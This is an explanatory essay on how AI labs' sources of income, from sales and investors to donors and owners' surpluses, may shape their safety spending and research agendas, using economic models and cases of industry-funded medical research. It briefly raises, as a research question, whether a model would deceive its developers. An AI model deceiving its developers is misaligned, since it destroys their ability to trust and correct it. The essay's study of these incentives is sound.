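# How an AI Lab's Sources of Income Shape Its Safety Priorities and Research Agenda

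## Who pays for AI research and what the money can change

An AI lab is a company or research group that builds large AI models and studies how they behave. The work is expensive, mostly because of the computing power it needs, and labs fund it in very different ways. Some sell access to their models or shares in the company. Google DeepMind uses the advertising profits of its parent company, the Chinese lab DeepSeek long drew on its founder's fortune, and other labs have relied partly on donations or contracts with defense ministries. Most labs combine several of these sources, and the mix changes as they grow.

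An AI lab's sources of income matter to anyone worried about harm from advanced AI, because preventing harm often reduces income. A lab may have to delay a product, give computing power to research that no customer asked for, or turn a client away. Whether it can afford to do so depends partly on who pays it. The source of income may also affect which questions the lab's researchers study, and this effect is probably easier to miss.

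### What each kind of payer expects

Customers expect a product that does what they bought it for, and they can leave when their contract or billing month ends. Losing one customer usually means losing little revenue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses, got about 25% of its revenue from its five largest customers in the first nine months of 2026, and none brought in more than 10%, according to the investor research site Sacra. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has more than 100 million paying users and earns about half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). No single subscriber has any leverage over OpenAI, but a change that annoys millions of them at once could hurt it. Customers therefore influence a lab mostly through its managers' guesses about what buyers in general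 will accept. Advertisers are customers too, but they buy the attention of the people using the product, and OpenAI now sells them space in ChatGPT.

Investors pay now for a share of later profits, and the price they accept gives some idea of how large they expect those profits to be. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). That is about 25 times its annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, which makes sense only if the company grows a lot. When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company would use the money to "continue building the enterprise-grade products and models" its customers rely on.

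An investor who has bought new shares from a lab cannot ask for the money back, but can refuse to invest in the next round. That gives the investor power only over a lab that needs another round, as OpenAI does. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so customers covered a little under half of its costs.

A lab can make an operating profit and still want investors if it means to keep growing as fast as Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus for the company's public share sale, counts $131 billion still in hand out of $141 billion raised and gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes that had risen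 in value, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The company also has commitments to buy computing power that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It raised another $81.3 billion by listing on the Nasdaq on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

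Donors receive nothing they could sell. They give because they share a purpose with the lab, which the grant agreement sometimes spells out, and their main power is to refuse further funding. Donations suit research that has no buyer, but they also tie the work to the beliefs of a fairly small number of rich people and foundations.

A government that signs a contract with an AI lab wants a particular service on its own terms, often with rules on secrecy and permitted use that a private customer could rarely impose. It can cancel like any client, but it also has powers no other payer has, because it writes the laws the lab works under and decides who may bid for other government contracts.

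The last source of income is the owner's surplus, which is money the owner of a lab has left over from another business, such as a search engine or a trading firm. A lab funded this way has no outside payer to satisfy. The owner can spend the surplus on safety or on speed, and can stop funding the lab at any time for any reason. The surplus can also run short. Free cash flow (the cash left after investment) at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, fell from $10.63 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.12 billion a year later, when capital spending reached $34.91 billion for the quarter as the company built up its AI infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

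### Six labs in late 2026

Several of the big labs belong to larger companies, whose revenue figures include other businesses. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). About 64% of that, $82.0 billion, came from advertising, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). Meta (2026) reported total revenue of $64.6 billion, and nearly 98% of that came from advertising. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX's AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue, and part of the segment's revenue was rent that Anthropic and Google paid for computing capacity, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

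Part of the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported revenue comes from accounting. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of sales in some partner channels. DeepSeek's revenue is much smaller. The Information reported that it was $70.7 million for the first seven months of 2026, about a hundredth of what the company raised from investors that June.

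| Lab | Main income source | Latest total revenue | Who holds control | Source for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sales, mainly to businesses | About $17bn (Jul–Sep 2026) | A trust that elects most of the board, and the founders | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI | Sales to consumers and businesses, with investors covering losses | $10bn (Jul–Sep 2026) | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | The Straits Times |
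| Google DeepMind | Parent's profits, largely from advertising | Alphabet: $127.6bn (Jul–Sep 2026) | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most votes | Xinhua |
| Meta | Advertising | $64.6bn (Jul–Sep 2026) | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most votes | Meta |
| xAI | Parent's income, including computing leases | SpaceX: $14.6bn (Jul–Sep 2026) | Elon Musk | Gerut |
| DeepSeek | Founder's wealth and, since June 2026, investors | $70.7m (Jan–Jul 2026) | Founder Liang Wenfeng | The Information |

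The people who control these labs are mostly not the people who fund them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes classes of shares that leave ordinary public shareholders with little say, and Meta plans to issue non-voting shares from January 2027. Until June 2026, one man both funded and controlled DeepSeek. Elsewhere, a funder who wants to change what a lab does has to persuade the people who control it or make them fear losing the money.

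### Safety priority and research agenda

That kind of pressure could change a lab's safety priority or its research agenda. A lab's safety priority is how much computing power, staff and time it devotes to preventing harm, and how much income it forgoes to do so. Its research agenda is the set of questions it chooses to study, and a whole field can have one too. A lab can have a high safety priority and a narrow research agenda. For example, it might spend heavily on safety but put nearly all of that money into stopping users from extracting forbidden answers, which business customers care about, while hardly anyone there studies whether a model would deceive its developers. If the agenda were narrow because of who pays, the lab would have agenda bias, which is a shift in the questions a lab or field studies that is caused by its funding. Even if every paper in a field with agenda bias is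 correct, someone who reads them all will still get a lopsided picture.

Nobody can directly observe a lab's safety priorities or research agenda, but the share of computing power that goes to safety work is a good sign of them, because every team in a lab wants more computing power. What that share means depends heavily on the total it is measured against. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, which was to work on controlling AI smarter than people, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date. Because that amount was fixed, the team's share would fall to 2% if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, even if the company kept its promise. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that it had at times struggled to get computing power.

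Outsiders can track staffing more easily, through job advertisements and the author lists of papers. But labs decide which jobs to call safety jobs, and some safety work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, also improves a product.

Counts of a lab's papers by topic give some evidence of its research agenda, but they can mislead when the lab publishes selectively. Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers a year, 20 of them on safety. If it starts withholding 50 of the others to protect its lead, the safety share of its publications doubles to 40% even though its research has not changed.

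Delaying or withholding a release costs a lab sales, so it is more convincing evidence of a commitment to safety than a promise. But labs also hold models back because they are short of computing power or because the model is not good enough yet, and they rarely dwell on those reasons in their announcements. Turning down income is perhaps the best evidence, though outsiders seldom hear about the contracts a lab declines. When they do, the refusal may have won the lab other customers or helped it recruit.

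A lab's stated priorities are weaker evidence than any of these, because such statements are easy to make and are written for an audience. In its prospectus, Anthropic points to its status as a public benefit corporation. This legal form obliges it to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. The duty is real, but the description does not specify how much weight each consideration gets, so a board could say it had struck a balance whether it gave safety a twentieth of its attention or half.

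A lab has a reason to overstate what it would sacrifice for safety when it is recruiting idealistic researchers, and to understate it when it is selling shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. He also reads it as committing Anthropic to slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. This is one commentator's reading, and lawyers' caution could explain some of the flat language. Still, if a company describes its approach to safety differently to different audiences, no single document will settle what it would do when safety conflicts with income. Public promises do have some use, since they give employees and journalists something specific to hold a lab to.

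### Why it is hard to show that money is the cause

Even if labs with one kind of income scored higher on a good measure of safety priority, there would be several reasons to be cautious about attributing the difference to income.

There are so few AI labs that comparing them reveals little about whether income source affects safety priorities. Suppose six labs were ranked by safety priority, three of them funded mainly by sales and three by other money. If income source made no difference, the three sellers would still take the top three places in one ranking out of twenty and the bottom three in another. Even the clearest possible pattern would therefore occur by chance one time in ten, while scientists commonly require a probability of one in twenty or less. The six labs also differ in age, size, country and leadership, any of which might explain the pattern. Medicine offers much more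 evidence because large numbers of drug trials name their sponsor, so its findings are worth examining before drawing conclusions about AI.

The six labs are also not independent of each other. Alphabet owns shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX, and it gained $99.0 billion on these and similar holdings in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $8.66 billion on them in the third. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Because a lab's rival may also be its shareholder or its supplier, sorting labs into separate groups by who pays them somewhat oversimplifies their finances.

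It is hard to tell whether funding shapes a lab's priorities when the founders chose both the funding and the mission. Several senior people left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over how to develop AI safely, and started Anthropic. They then chose its legal form, its first investors and the kind of customer it would seek. If Anthropic does more for safety than some competitor, the founders' convictions may explain both that and how the company makes its money. A lab's research can also affect its income, since work that makes a model more reliable may attract cautious business customers.

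Comparing a lab with its own past partly avoids this problem, since the founders stay the same while the money changes. Anthropic's stock listing and DeepSeek's first outside investors both allow such a comparison. But other things usually change at the same time as a lab's funding. The Information reported that DeepSeek sought investors because it was alarmed by Mythos, a new Anthropic model. If DeepSeek's research now changes direction, the timing alone won't show whether the investors or the alarm caused it.

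Labs do not disclose most of what they spend on safety. Meta and Alphabet, for example, publish their advertising revenue every quarter but report research and development as a single total, with no separate figure for safety. When a lab does give a safety figure, it has chosen what to count. Outsiders have to infer the rest from papers, job advertisements, leaks and the accounts of people who have quit, and people who quit over safety are not a random sample of the staff.

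## How dependence on a payer becomes influence

A payer can influence a lab without giving it orders, because the lab's managers know what they would lose if the money stopped. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) built a general theory on this point in *The External Control of Organizations*, known as resource dependence theory. They explained what an organization does mainly by its surroundings, above all by who controls the things it needs.

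The theory takes its idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that one party has power over a second when the second needs something from the first and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power* explains that Emerson rejected the usual view of power as an attribute of a person.

According to AcaWiki's summary of *The external control of organizations*, an organization becomes more dependent when a resource is important to it, when few suppliers control that resource, and when those suppliers are free to decide where it goes. A customer halfway through a five-year contract may provide a large part of a lab's income and still have little influence until renewal, because it cannot yet withhold the money.

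A lab's dependence on a payer is the income it would lose and could not replace if the payer left. For example, a lab with a yearly budget of $100 million might get $30 million from one customer and $10 million from a foundation, for research that nobody else wants to fund. If the customer left, others would soon buy $25 million of the same service, so the lab would lose $5 million. If the foundation left, the lab would lose the full $10 million. The lab therefore has more reason to worry about losing the foundation than the customer.

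The same reasoning applies to anyone else who controls something a lab needs, including chipmakers, cloud companies and skilled researchers. Some of them also depend on the lab. A cloud company that has built data centers for one large AI customer would find it expensive to cut that customer off, so its threats to do so are less believable. A government can have more influence over a lab than its payments alone would give it, because it also has other powers, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

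Pfeffer and Salancik supported the theory with cases of firms that relied on governments. In one, Israeli managers said how much profit they would give up to invest in a development area the government had created, and those whose firms depended more on the government said they would give up more. The managers only stated what they would do, so this is fairly weak evidence. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) takes up Pfeffer's later worry that the theory had become "little more than an appealing metaphor". For AI labs, the theory provides a sensible list of things to check, but no way to calculate how much a lab will concede to keep a payer.

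### Work that a payer cannot measure

A lab tries to please a payer it depends on, and what the payer can see largely determines which work suffers as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher paid this way has a reason to spend less time on those two.

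In their model, the worker can move attention freely between tasks and spends each hour wherever it earns most. If one task earns a bonus and the other earns nothing, the worker spends all their time on the task with the bonus.

An employer sometimes does best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom show this for a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful the builder is. If a careless job is worthless however early it is finished, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a builder who does not mind risk. The argument also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay because they enjoy it, so a builder on a fixed wage is willing to divide that work between speed and care as the homeowner asks.

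An AI lab's business customers can measure how fast a model answers, what it costs and how often the code it writes runs, but not whether it would deceive its developers in a situation that has not come up yet. Sales revenue therefore works like a bonus for the measurable tasks. A grant or funding from an owner's surplus is closer to a fixed wage, because it does not rise with every improvement a customer notices. But such funding helps safety only if the people running the lab already want to do some safety work.

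An employer who cannot reward a task directly can still encourage it by making competing tasks less rewarding or by forbidding them for a while. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why employers rely so much on rules where performance is hard to measure. For example, a rule that no model goes on sale until its safety tests are complete would remove most of the gain from rushing, even though it pays nobody for good testing.

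Their other remedy is to put the hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs, so that strong incentives for product staff cannot pull anyone away from them. AI labs do something similar by setting up safety teams. But a safety team still needs the same computers as the rest of the lab. OpenAI's team for controlling AI smarter than people was separate, but it still struggled to get computing power.

### Dividing 100 units of computing power

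A small example shows how sharply the division of computing power can respond to money. Suppose a lab has 100 units, gives x of them to product work and the remaining 100 − x to safety work, and chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

r√x + s√(100 − x)

Here r is the weight the lab's managers put on product results and s is the weight they put on safety results. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times as much computing power produces only twice the result.

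The best division is the one where an extra unit would add the same amount on either side:

r / (2√x) = s / (2√(100 − x))

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the share of computing power that goes to safety:

s² / (r² + s²)

If r and s are equal, safety gets 50%. If r is twice s, it gets 20%, and if r is three times s, it gets 10%. A lab can therefore care a fair amount about safety and still give it a small share. But unlike the teacher with a bonus, who drops creative thinking completely, the lab always does some safety work while s is above zero, because the first few units achieve so much.

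Dependence on customers raises r, since a lab that would go bankrupt without them has to value whatever keeps them. A donor who pays for safety research raises s, and so does a customer who insists on it. A lab that becomes more commercial may even do more safety work in total. If r starts equal to s and rises to three times s while the lab's computing power grows from 100 units to 1,000, the share of computing power used for safety falls from 50% to 10%, but the amount doubles from 50 units to 100. Whether the world is safer as a result depends on how much more dangerous the larger models are.

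Safety research can also have commercial value, called its co-benefit, on top of its value for preventing harm. For instance, a method that stops a model from inventing facts makes the model safer and easier to sell. If safety results earn a fraction c of what product results earn, the weight on safety becomes s + cr. With r = 3, s = 1 and c = 0.5, that weight is 2.5, and the share for safety rises from 10% to about 41%.

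An outsider who saw this lab spend 41% of its computing power on safety could not tell why. A lab with no co-benefit would spend the same share if its managers cared more about safety (s = 2.5). The two labs would differ only if safety stopped selling, in which case the first would fall back to 10% and the second would stay at 41%.

The increase also goes only to safety work that customers value. Suppose the lab now divides its computing power among product work, safety work that customers value and safety work that they do not, with the same square-root returns for each. Without any co-benefit, the weights are 3, 1 and 1, and each kind of safety work gets about 9% of the computing power. With a co-benefit of 0.5 for the safety work customers value, the weights become 3, 2.5 and 1. Safety's total share then rises from 18% to about 45%, but the share for safety work customers do not value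 falls from 9% to 6%, because the lab moves computing power from it to the kind they do value.

That would be agenda bias, and counting a lab's published safety research by topic might reveal it. The example is not evidence that labs behave this way, because nobody outside them knows r, s or c.

### Who should choose the questions

Managers who depend on a payer may also want to tell researchers what to study, and sometimes they should. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) compares universities, where scientists choose their own projects, with firms, where managers can choose for them. Scientists value this freedom and accept lower pay to have it, but they may use it to work on something interesting that does not advance the project.

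Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that takes ten stages of research and will be worth $10 billion if all ten succeed. At the last stage, salaries hardly matter next to $10 billion, so a manager who keeps everyone on the task is worth having. At the first stage, even a success might leave only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through the rest, so that success is worth about $10 million. It then matters a good deal whether a scientist costs $200,000 a year in a firm or $100,000 in a university.

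In general, a firm should take charge when pV is greater than z, where p is the chance that a stage succeeds if a scientist works on it as a manager would want, V is the value of succeeding, and z is the extra pay that would make up for having to follow a disliked approach. Early in a long project, V is small because so many later stages could still fail. V grows as the project advances, so control should pass from scientists to a firm at some point and never pass back.

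A firm that takes over a project too early can make it less likely to succeed. In an eight-stage example from Aghion and colleagues' paper, the project has a 7.8% chance of success if scientists keep control for three stages, but only 4.4% if a firm takes over after the first. The firm has to pay more for each scientist, so it hires only about two for the second stage. The example exaggerates the gap somewhat because it treats academic scientists as free to employ. Scott Stern's study of biologists with several job offers, which the paper cites, put the actual difference in pay at roughly 20–30%.

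Firms also tend to abandon basic questions when a line of research splits into several projects. If one project is two stages from a sale and another is five, a firm may put all its scientists on the nearer one, even when the more distant one would be worth more if scientists were paid university wages.

By this reasoning, researchers who study how to control AI systems that do not exist yet should choose their own questions, and managers should direct work to fix a known weakness before a release. But the comparison with drugs fails in two ways. A finding that prevents a disaster may have no market value, so a firm could neglect it even at the last stage. And few universities can afford the computing power to train or study the largest models, so leaving a question to universities may mean that nobody can answer it.

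A lab could promise its safety researchers academic freedom. In the basic version of Aghion and colleagues' model, however, a firm cannot make that promise credible, because its managers will redirect researchers once they see a more profitable use for them. Their main conclusion still holds when they consider firms that leave scientists some real authority. A lab that badly needs its next product to sell would presumably find the promise especially hard to keep.

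### When labs race each other

Rivals can push a lab toward speed no matter who funds it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. The model assumes that being first is extremely valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

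If more firms divide the same total resources, a larger share of them goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, each one expects to lose from AGI's arrival but races anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that since a catastrophe would also affect firms that stayed out, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

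Suppose, using invented numbers, that five equally matched firms race for a prize worth 10, with a 40% risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 20. A firm's expected gain is 1.2 (a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe) and its expected loss is 8, for a net expected loss of 6.8. If it dropped out and the risk fell to 38%, it would still expect to lose 7.6. Each firm therefore does better by racing, although all five would prefer that nobody raced.

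In this model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more money lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe, because firms can pay for more safety work as well as faster development. Once there are so many firms that they expect to lose from AGI, more money raises that risk. The source of the money makes no difference, so a lab funded by its founder's fortune would face the same pressure from rivals as one funded by sales.

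The result on the number of firms is not very robust. In an earlier model by one of the same economists (Polborn, 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*), a single developer is the safest case, two are the most dangerous, and adding more makes them less reckless. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if any developer passes an unknown threshold.

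With N equal developers, the gain from loosening the limits a little is proportional to (N − 1)/N². This fraction falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. The harm from being wiped out does not shrink in the same way. In both models, though, rivalry makes developers less careful than they would be alone.

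In Polborn's model, a lab that tries to set a good example by being stricter than the loosest developer reduces its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all developers settle on the same limits. Which limits can last depends only on the developer that most wants to win. A more patient source of money would therefore change nothing unless it went to that developer.

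This conclusion holds only if a second reckless developer adds no danger beyond the first. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the case where unsafe AI from a lab that loses the race can also cause a catastrophe. If the danger is high enough, pausing can then be the only stable outcome, because each lab that stops removes the risk its own AI would have added. Real systems could fail for shared or separate reasons, and labs have less incentive to race if the reasons are separate.

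In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but they may instead wait to learn from a rival's experience. They can then enter later than they would if they were maximizing their joint profits.

### Staff, reputation, liability and regulation

The race models and the computing example treat each lab as a single decision-maker, although its researchers can quit. The lab depends on researchers much as it depends on money. Aghion and colleagues suggest that some scientists would not give up their freedom for any salary. A lab that employs such people risks losing them if it cuts the work they came for. In the computing example with r = 3 and no co-benefit, if the threat of resignations raised s from 1 to 1.5, the share for safety would double from 10% to 20%, which weakens the result but does not reverse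 it. Employees who own stock in the lab also have a reason to want its next product to sell, so staff pressure may not favor safety at all.

Reputation can reverse the multitask result for failures that customers eventually notice. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss restaurant chains, where a franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales while the manager of a company-owned restaurant usually gets no bonus. The franchisee can have such a strong incentive to sell because neglecting the restaurant would make their own business less valuable. Founders who expect to own an AI lab for decades have a similar reason to protect its name. But reputational damage comes only after a failure, so the threat of it offers little protection against a first failure severe enough to destroy the business.

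Liability would make a lab pay for harm to other people, which directly raises s. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while knowledge of how to make it safe advances at a fixed rate. If the firms bear any of society's losses from a disaster, they find it easier to hold each other to a slower pace. Faster safety research can't replace this liability, because both firms may still race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the technology can. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* models two competing countries, each of which may deploy AGI even when it expects to lose by doing so. Waiting becomes worthwhile again once the country that deploys bears enough of the damage.

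Large enough liability can therefore reverse the race, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If OpenAI caused $10 trillion of harm, it could cover at most an eighth of that at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking, and its shareholders would have no financial reason to worry about the rest.

Regulation can also reverse the result, because if it holds every lab to the same limit, none loses ground by being careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this may be why some AI companies ask for rules while spending billions on the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI (2026)* uses a scenario in which three companies developing AI at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. Those percentages are assumptions, so they do not show that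 such a cap would work. In the model, removing only the contest to be first closes most of the gap between racing and coordinated development. If that is right, the hope of winning drives the race more than labs' failure to count the harm to others.

A regulator still has to measure what it requires, and may be no better at that than a customer. Suppose a law made every lab use at least 30% of its computing power for safety. The lab in the three-way example already uses about 45%, so it could comply without raising the 6% it gives to the safety work that no customer wants.

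## How funding selects questions and researchers

A lab's managers can decide what their own staff study, but a whole research field's agenda results from the separate choices of many scientists. A company can change that agenda by giving more money to scientists whose work already suits the company, without persuading or bribing any of them.

Holman and Bruner (2017) argued in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that industry can bias a field even if every researcher in it is honest, through a process they called industrial selection. This can happen when researchers start out with different methods, the field rewards whoever produces the most, and industry chooses whom to fund.

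### Heart drugs and the quick test

Their main case is drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors knew that an irregular heartbeat came before most heart attacks, so they expected drugs that suppressed it to save lives. In a large randomized trial reported in 1989, these drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By then the drugs were widely used, and by one estimate they caused tens of thousands of deaths, if not hundreds of thousands.

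Since the late 1970s, researchers had disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which takes years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks and costs far less. Drug companies looking for academic partners went to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. The companies also organized a conference on how the US drug regulator should judge such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths would be "unreasonably expensive".

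The companies did not fund the researchers who counted deaths, though they did not attack them either. Researchers with company money published more, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels, and the quick test gradually became standard, even among scientists who took no industry money.

According to Holman and Bruner, Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with companies, so the money had not changed his views. Winkle began testing the drugs much more rigorously after he noticed a possibly deadly side effect, and the companies canceled his contracts. The cancellations are probably the strongest evidence of selection in the case, because a company that only wanted the best research would have had no reason to drop him then. Still, the quick test might have spread without company money, since anyone who used it could publish sooner. It is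 unclear from the history alone how much the companies added to its spread.

Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers choosing between a drug and no treatment. The success rate is 50% without treatment and 45% with the drug, but each researcher's method makes these rates look slightly higher or lower than they are. A company funds anyone whose method favors the drug by more than a few percentage points, and the funded researchers run more trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one.

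Even modest company funding made the community considerably less likely to settle on the right answer, although the program gave the simulated researchers no way to respond to money. The company had no effect when they all used the same method. But larger differences in method led more communities to the wrong answer even without a company, so industry funding made an existing weakness worse.

### Ten research groups

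A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose ten groups study a harm that really exists. Five use methods that detect it 80% of the time, and five use methods that detect it 40% of the time. If each group publishes one study a year, the share of studies that find the harm is:

(5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.4) / 10 = 60%

A company now funds the five groups with the less sensitive methods, and they triple their output:

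(5 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.4) / 20 = 50%

Someone who judges the question by counting studies would now think scientists were evenly split, even though nobody changed a method or misreported a result.

The shift continues when new researchers learn from the most productive groups. Suppose all ten groups retire, and their successors choose methods in proportion to the number of studies published with each. Since 15 of the 20 studies used the less sensitive methods, an average of 7.5 of the ten new groups will use them. If the company again triples those groups' output, the share of studies that find the harm falls to 44%, then to 41% in the next generation. Nine of the ten groups would by then use the less sensitive methods, so the share would recover only to 44% if the company stopped paying.

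Public money can worsen the bias that company funding creates. Holman and Bruner added an independent agency to their simulation and had it fund the most productive researchers, as a merit-based agency might. The company's money had already helped the researchers it favored to qualify, so the agency mostly amplified the company's choices. In the ten-group example, an agency that doubled the output of every group publishing at least three studies a year would reduce the share of studies that find the harm from 50% to about 46%.

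The simulated community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work in judging applicants. Holman and Bruner expect some opposition to this rule because it disregards research that may be good.

An AI lab could cause a similar shift by giving computing power or early model access to outside researchers whose tests rarely find anything alarming. The lab might honestly consider those tests the most sensible ones.

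### Sharing other people's results

A company can also mislead people with research it did not pay for. In 1954 a committee set up by American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized research favorable to smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this selective sharing and uses a simulation to study when it works.

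In one set of simulations, scientists compare an action that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds slightly more often. Policymakers do no experiments themselves but hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards to the policymakers only those that favor the worse action. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly identified the better action while the policymakers became almost certain that the worse one was better, although every result they had seen was genuine.

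The propagandist relies on results that mislead by chance. If the better action succeeds 55% of the time, a ten-trial study will record successes in fewer than half its trials about 26% of the time. Twenty scientists running studies of that size would produce about five misleading results per round. With 100 trials per study, the rate falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. Weatherall and colleagues therefore suggest that funders pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones.

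Policymakers who consult more scientists are harder to fool, but adding scientists to the field does not necessarily help. A policymaker with time to consult only a few of them gains nothing from a larger field, while the propagandist has more results to choose from.

Selective sharing and industrial selection can reinforce each other. In the ten-group example, ten of the year's 20 studies miss the harm after the company triples its favorites' output. Suppose a regulator has read four studies, two of which found the harm. The company then sends all ten that missed it, including the two the regulator has already read. The regulator now has two studies that found the harm and ten that missed it. Before it began funding anyone, the company would have had only four such studies to send.

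Weatherall and colleagues think selective sharing is often more effective than running studies and publishing only the convenient ones, which costs more and may lead readers to discount the results because of their sponsor. Journalists can have a similar effect by accident. In another version of the simulation, a journalist who always reported one result from each side slowed policymakers' learning but did not reverse it. The simulated policymakers take the evidence they receive at face value, but a real regulator who knew who had sent the studies could take the source into account.

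### Questions that point elsewhere

The tobacco companies also paid for sound and important research. They supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His results were useful to the companies because they drew attention to a cause of lung cancer other than cigarettes.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this industrial distraction and argue that technology companies do it too. One of their examples is a Facebook study that concluded users were more responsible than the company's algorithm for political polarization. Another is research that Google, Facebook and Twitter supported on labels that discourage users from sharing false stories. Such labels may work, but studying them directs attention to what users do and away from how the companies design their products. The article does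 not measure how much company-funded research fits this pattern.

Health researchers have done more to quantify how funding influences the choice of research questions. A 2018 scoping review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues mapped the existing studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. They searched three databases up to September 2017 and found 36 relevant articles. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor, seven analyzed companies' internal documents, and ten asked researchers about their experiences.

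The 19 comparisons showed that industry tends to favor questions about things it can sell. According to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), medical companies mostly fund research on drugs and devices, and food companies prefer to fund research on single nutrients rather than whole diets, because they can then advertise products that contain the nutrient. Each comparison covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether funding led researchers to those topics or went to researchers already studying them. Either would produce agenda bias if the funded researchers then did more of the field's work.

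In a separate study of projects funded by food companies, Fabbri and colleagues found that about 40% examined physical activity as a factor in health. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* gives the share on highly processed foods as 10%. These figures cover only Coca-Cola and a research center of the chocolate maker Mars, because no other companies had published enough detail to analyze. For comparison, it would help to know how often nutrition researchers without company funding study exercise.

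*Whose shoulders is health research standing on* notes that some studies found company money shifted universities' agendas toward private needs, while others found no significant shift. Many of these studies relied on interviews and surveys, but scientists may not notice an outside influence on their own choice of topic. Studies that look only at scientists with direct company ties may also miss influence on others, such as the researchers who adopted the quick heart-drug test without industry money.

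### The sugar documents

The best-known dispute about sponsored nutrition research concerns sugar. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016), in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, pieced together the history from internal documents of the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group. In 1965 the foundation sponsored its first project on heart disease, a literature review by Harvard nutrition scientists. The reviewers named fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. They did not disclose the foundation's funding, and journals did not then require them to.

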